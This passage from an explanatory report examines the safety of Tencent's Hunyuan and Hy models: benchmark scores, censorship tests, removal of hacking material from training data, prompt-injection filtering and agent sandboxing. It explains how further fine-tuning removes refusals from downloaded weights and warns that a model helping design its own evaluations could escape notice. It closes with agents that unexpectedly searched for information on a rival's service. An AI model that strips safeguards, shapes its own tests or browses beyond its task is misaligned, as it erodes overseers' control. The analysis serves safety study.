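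| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 82.27 | 90.15 | 83.99 | 68.35 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 4 | 79.38 | 78.32 | 86.43 | 69.77 |
| Hunyuan-T1-Vision | 26 | 53.67 | 39.97 | 48.91 | 72.18 |
| Hunyuan-T1 | 42 | 38.83 | 9.91 | 24.91 | 76.83 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 53 | 24.54 | 28.21 | 8.30 | 50.08 |

All three Tencent models did best on truthfulness, which includes hallucination and misleading content. This category covers the only danger Tong mentioned to CNBC. Hunyuan-T1 ranked sixth of 57 on truthfulness, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Max, but second to last on public safety. Hunyuan-A13B ranked last on privacy, which covers leaks of personal information and help with surveillance.

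The public safety category draws on Chinese law, but its topics include cybercrime, terrorism, weapons and drugs, which American developers also restrict. That probably explains why American models ranked highest in it. Hunyuan-T1's low score doesn't show that it would fail the national standard. The benchmark includes deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and its scores are relative, whereas the standard has a fixed pass mark. The judge was DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the models being compared, although it agreed with human reviewers in 98.5 percent of 200 sampled comparisons. Truthfulness had only 102 questions, so small score differences there mean little.

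In *CSSBench*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested ten small Chinese models that can run on cheap hardware. They disguised harmful requests in ways common on the Chinese internet, such as replacing characters with others that sound alike. Tencent's three models gave unsafe answers in 41 to 45 percent of cases overall, compared with a range of 31 to 47 percent across all ten models.

Those overall figures need some care because they aren't simple averages of the six subject areas, even though the areas are about equal in size. A simple average would give Hunyuan-1.8B about 31 percent and Hunyuan-0.5B about 32 percent, the two best results of the ten. The three Tencent models did relatively well on adult content but were the three worst on health and medical misinformation, with unsafe answers in 22 to 27 percent of cases. All three are much smaller than Hunyuan-T1.

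Zhou and colleagues ran the models on their own machines, without extra safety instructions. Someone using a Tencent service may get fewer unsafe answers, because the service can filter them. A company that follows Tong's advice and runs an open model itself gets unfiltered answers and has to add its own filters.

There is less evidence about political censorship in Tencent's models than in its rivals'. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) covers four Chinese models, none from Tencent. Asked in English, DeepSeek's model refused 90.3 percent of requests about China and 11.1 percent of those about other countries; ByteDance's Doubao refused 98.6 percent and 61.1 percent, respectively.

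Taiwan's National Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, ran the most relevant test of a Tencent product in 2025, when it examined Tencent's chatbot app Yuanbao and four other Chinese apps. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025) reports that all five produced statements that Taiwan is not a country. The bureau also said the models avoided terms such as "democracy" and "human rights". According to the Taipei Times (2025), the content test used ten indicators from Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center. A separate inspection of how the apps handle data found that Yuanbao and Doubao each violated 10 of 15 security indicators.

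The bureau has an obvious interest in the subject, and the news reports don't give separate content scores for each app. Still, answers that follow Beijing's position on Taiwan are to be expected under Article 4's ban on inciting separatism. The results are weaker evidence about Hunyuan itself, because Yuanbao by then also let users choose DeepSeek's model.

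## What Tong and Tencent have said and done since the launch

Tong said in an interview with the Beijing News, *对话汤道生* (2026), that 80 percent of users of Tencent's chatbot app Yuanbao were using Hunyuan by June 2026. He also said the app was retaining users better than before. He gave much of the credit to Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had become Tencent's chief AI scientist and the head of Hunyuan.

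Tong said the Hunyuan team used to care a great deal about public benchmarks, which developers use to compare their models, but now treated users' experience of the product as its most important measure. He also said Yao had found that Tencent had plenty of data but that its quality was too low. Much of the early work on the Hy3 preview therefore went into improving the data, including removing material that did little for training or even harmed it.

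Tong used "harmful" here for data that makes a model worse, such as garbled or false text, not for data about dangerous subjects. A clear and accurate manual on breaking into servers could be excellent training data by that standard. Tencent removed hacking material from the data for Hy4 later in the year, but for a different reason.

Cleaner data should make a model more reliable. The remark also differs from Tong's earlier argument. In 2023 he cited the errors and rumours in public text as a reason for companies to choose narrower models. Three years later he described how Tencent had cleaned up the data for its general model.

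### Benchmarks, users and previews

Tong and Yao had discussed the same subjects on stage at a Tencent Cloud conference in Beijing on 5 June. Deng (2026), in *Tencent's AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a 'long-term game'*, quotes only Yao, but a Chinese transcript, *汤道生姚顺雨一小时对谈* (2026), includes Tong's side. When Tong asked how Tencent's own tests differed from public rankings, Yao replied that developers can easily overfit to the rankings by tuning a model to their questions without improving it elsewhere. He added that benchmark questions tend to be long and precise, while real users type a vague line or two and keep following up. Tong agreed, recalling that Yuanbao had struggled early on to follow instructions over several turns and that the way people reworded their requests didn't resemble the benchmarks.

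User experience and retention are poor measures of whether a model's answers are true, though. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar drug can't tell an invented side effect from a real one, and may prefer a fluent wrong answer to an honest refusal. Internal tests built from real conversations can catch such errors if the graders check the facts, but outsiders can't repeat them. Using these tests instead of public benchmarks is probably worthwhile for improving the model, but it leaves customers with less they can check.

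Tong also compared older software to ready-made dishes that users pick from a menu, and AI products to an open kitchen where they can order anything. The maker can't predict what users will ask for, so it has to rely on the model's understanding, reasoning and use of tools. His point was about product design, but it also applies to safety, because no developer can test every request in advance.

Tencent has responded partly by letting the public test its models. Yao said one of the main purposes of releasing a preview was to find problems the rankings had missed. Tencent released a preview of Hy4 in August and wrote in the model card, *Hy4 Preview*, that it "would rather ship early and hear what breaks". It also listed known faults, including the model's tendency to spend too long on complex tasks and to check its own work too often.

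In its November press release, Tencent said that the finished Hy4 had a hallucination rate of 7.2 percent in internal tests, down from 12.95 percent in the preview, and that errors from unsupported assumptions had fallen from 23.1 to 5.6 percent. The hallucination rate fell by about 44 percent, but Tencent had called the preview unfinished. Hy4's rate is also higher than the 5.4 percent Tencent gave for Hy3 in July, though this doesn't show that Hy4 is worse, because the tests probably differ. Tencent reported the Hy4 figures alongside work on searching for financial and workplace information, where up-to-date facts are hard to get right.

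### Tong's August essay

Tong wrote about Hunyuan's development in an August 2026 essay for an internal Tencent journal. According to the Securities Times report *汤道生回应"腾讯做AI慢了"* (2026), he was answering outsiders who thought Tencent had been slow in AI, and he admitted to some anxiety about it. He wrote that Hunyuan had been rebuilt several times, and that Hy3 had a simpler architecture and relied more on the quality of its training data. Yicai's *腾讯高管回应"腾讯做AI慢了"质疑* (2026) quotes him as saying that a severe shortage of computing power across the company had slowed model training and product development.

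The rebuilds limit what older tests can show about newer models. The University of Hong Kong, for example, scored Hunyuan-T1 in 2025, before Tencent rebuilt its infrastructure in January 2026. The shortage of computing power could also have affected safety, since thorough testing needs it too, but Tong mentioned only training and products.

Tong compared the race to a marathon in which the runners had perhaps just finished the first kilometre. He had used almost the same image on the day of the Hunyuan launch in September 2023. The comparison suits a company accused of starting late, but it's a poor measure of how far the technology had come in three years. Tong's remark that the "second half" of AI had only just begun echoes Yao, who had told the June audience that the phrase came from one of his blog posts and that people were overusing it.

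### Protections around the model

Another executive described Tencent's safety measures. Zhu Dianjun, a Tencent vice president and its editor-in-chief, spoke at a forum on AI security in Jinan on 15 September 2026. According to China Science Daily's *腾讯朱殿君* (2026), Zhu said that the more capable a model is, the heavier the responsibility for its safety, and described protections at three stages:

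- During training, Tencent keeps the computing resources for training, inference and data cleaning apart, to prevent leaks of training data and model files.
- During inference, it runs models in trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of the hardware that protect data while the model is processing it.
- In applications, a firewall checks what goes into and comes out of the model, and separate systems filter the content.

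The second measure fills a gap in the encryption Tong offered customers in 2023, because software has to decrypt records before it can use them. The firewall deals with attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model reads.

Zhu also covered agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a company's files. A model's mistakes do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent that invents a file name may delete the wrong file instead of just giving a wrong answer. Tencent puts agents in a sandbox that limits what they can reach, grants access to tools one at a time, records what the agents do, and checks add-ons from other suppliers. These measures are sensible, though Zhu gave no figures for how many attacks or errors they stop. His talk was also partly a sales pitch, since he presented several of the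 measures as products for Tencent's customers.

Nearly all of this protects services run by Tencent or by customers who have installed the same tools. It does little once someone has downloaded the model. That matters more for Tencent than for developers that keep their weights private, because every Hy language model released so far is open, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026).

### Filtering Hy4's training data

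Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November 2026 and said it had limited the model's cybersecurity training to "defensive" content. According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), the company filtered out material on exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw), reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates) and penetration testing (trying to break into a system, normally with the owner's permission). The launch followed a series of AI-driven cyberattacks around the world. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had taken a similar step in October.

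To filter training data, developers generally define what they want to exclude and collect examples of it. Because there are far too many documents for people to read, they use keyword lists or a small classifier to score each one, and drop those that score above a chosen limit. They then train the model on what remains. A stricter limit removes more dangerous text but also more harmless text about similar subjects.

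The purpose is to prevent the model from learning a skill, whereas refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model not to share it. Anyone with the weights can often remove the refusals by training the model a little further on examples in which it complies. With Hy4, an attacker may not need to do that, because Tencent also released the pretrained base model, according to 凤凰网, and developers normally add refusals after pretraining. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) adds that the licence permits modification and that Tencent supplied fine-tuning resources.

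| Protection | On Tencent's servers | On a downloaded copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking inputs and outputs | Works | Absent unless the user adds it |
| Refusal training | Works, with some failures | Further training can remove it |
| Filtering the training data | Works, with gaps | Still works, but an attacker can teach the missing material |

Filtering makes a model less capable, and defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. Hy4 will probably be less useful to penetration testers, whom companies hire to find their weak points, and to analysts who reverse-engineer malicious software to learn how to stop it. Tencent did not try to remove everything an attacker could use. Finding a software vulnerability is the first step in exploiting it, but Tencent trained Hy4 to find vulnerabilities and help repair them, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ*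 (2026), which draws on Reuters.

BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) says that Tencent removed Hy4's hacking abilities. That is probably too strong, because a model that programs well may work out some hacking techniques it was never shown.

Researchers who study open-weight models generally expect filtering to be harder to undo than refusal training, because an attacker has to teach the model something new. But they don't expect it to stop a determined attacker. Much of the missing material is public, so a skilled group could collect it and fine-tune the model on it. A less skilled user could paste it into a prompt, and Hy4 accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several manuals. Filtering is still worth doing because it raises the effort and expertise an attacker needs, and a model that anyone can download can't be recalled.

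### The system card and the biological tests

Tencent promised to release a system card with Hy4's weights and did so on 20 November. 凤凰网 reports that the card covers Tencent's safety tests, their results and the model's known risks, but gives none of the figures. Tencent had already stated its main conclusions at the launch. According to InternetUA, Tencent's security specialists found no sign that Hy4 increased the risk of hacking or of people getting around security protections, and found that the model couldn't make harmful biological experiments substantially easier.

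According to BigGo Finance, Tencent said Hy4 was far below high-risk thresholds in biology because it couldn't turn basic biological knowledge into workable laboratory instructions. How reassuring this is depends on where Tencent set the thresholds and how hard its testers tried. Testers should also fine-tune an open-weight model on dangerous material before testing it, because an attacker could do the same.

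The conclusion also depends on the model's lack of ability, and the next model may be more capable. 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了* (2026) reports that Tencent acknowledged a considerable gap between Hy4 and the best closed models. Tencent is trying to close that gap, so it will have to repeat the tests for every new version.

The card came out too late for outsiders' comments to influence the release. Companies could already use Hy4 through Tencent Cloud on 4 November, and ordinary users could try it in Yuanbao, more than two weeks before the card appeared. The weights came out on the same day as the card.

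### Misuse and loss of control

Yao's warning was much blunter than Tencent's statements about Hy4. At a science symposium that BigGo Finance reported on in November, he said that AI's cyber and biological capabilities "will reach a threshold where they can actually cause harm". He called on all Chinese and open-source AI companies to take the problem seriously, and thought biological capabilities might be harder to manage than cyber ones. Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba had just helped draft a report for the World Internet Conference, which warned that AI's growing ability to design pathogens poses public health risks.

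Yao nevertheless defended open models, arguing that they can help strengthen defences. The argument is fairly persuasive for software, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. It is weaker for biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software patch. Yao also plans an "autonomous science lab" that would run complex experiments from start to finish. Such a lab could speed up drug discovery, but it would require AI that can turn knowledge into practical procedures. Tencent said Hy4 was safe because it lacked this ability.

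These are worries about misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. Loss of control means that an AI system itself acts in ways its operators didn't intend and can't reliably stop. Filtering out hacking material helps a little to prevent loss of control, because a model with weaker hacking skills is less able to break out of its restrictions. The sandboxes and permissions that Zhu described address it more directly.

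Tencent is giving its models a larger part in their own development. The company said that the Hy4 preview proposed changes to its training methods, data and evaluations, ran experiments, and used the results in further rounds. Tencent called this an early recursive self-improvement loop. The preview also reworked the system that runs it and raised its throughput by 31.8 percent. 智东西 reports that Hy4, working with a Tencent research agent, later made the training of a smaller model 20.1 percent faster. So far these are mostly engineering gains. The model's part in evaluations deserves more attention, because if a model helps design its own tests, people need an independent way to notice when those tests miss something.

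The concerns of 2023 were narrower. Tong talked about privacy, company data and false information, and Jiang Jie about hallucination. These problems remain, and even a weak chatbot can leak a customer's address or invent a refund policy, but a model has to be strong to be much help with a cyberattack.

Tong does not discuss misuse or loss of control in the June interview, and neither subject appears in the news summaries of his August essay. This is weak evidence about his views, since the interview and essay dealt mainly with products and competition, and he may have addressed the risks elsewhere.

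In October 2026, Tencent disclosed an incident involving the business Tong runs, according to InternetUA. Tencent was using agents linked to Tencent Cloud to test other companies' models, and while browsing the web the agents had unexpectedly searched for information on Amap, a mapping service owned by Alibaba. Tencent said that its Hunyuan models weren't responsible and that an internal review had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. It promised tighter control over agents' internet access and closer monitoring. The report attributes these statements to the company and doesn't quote Tong.
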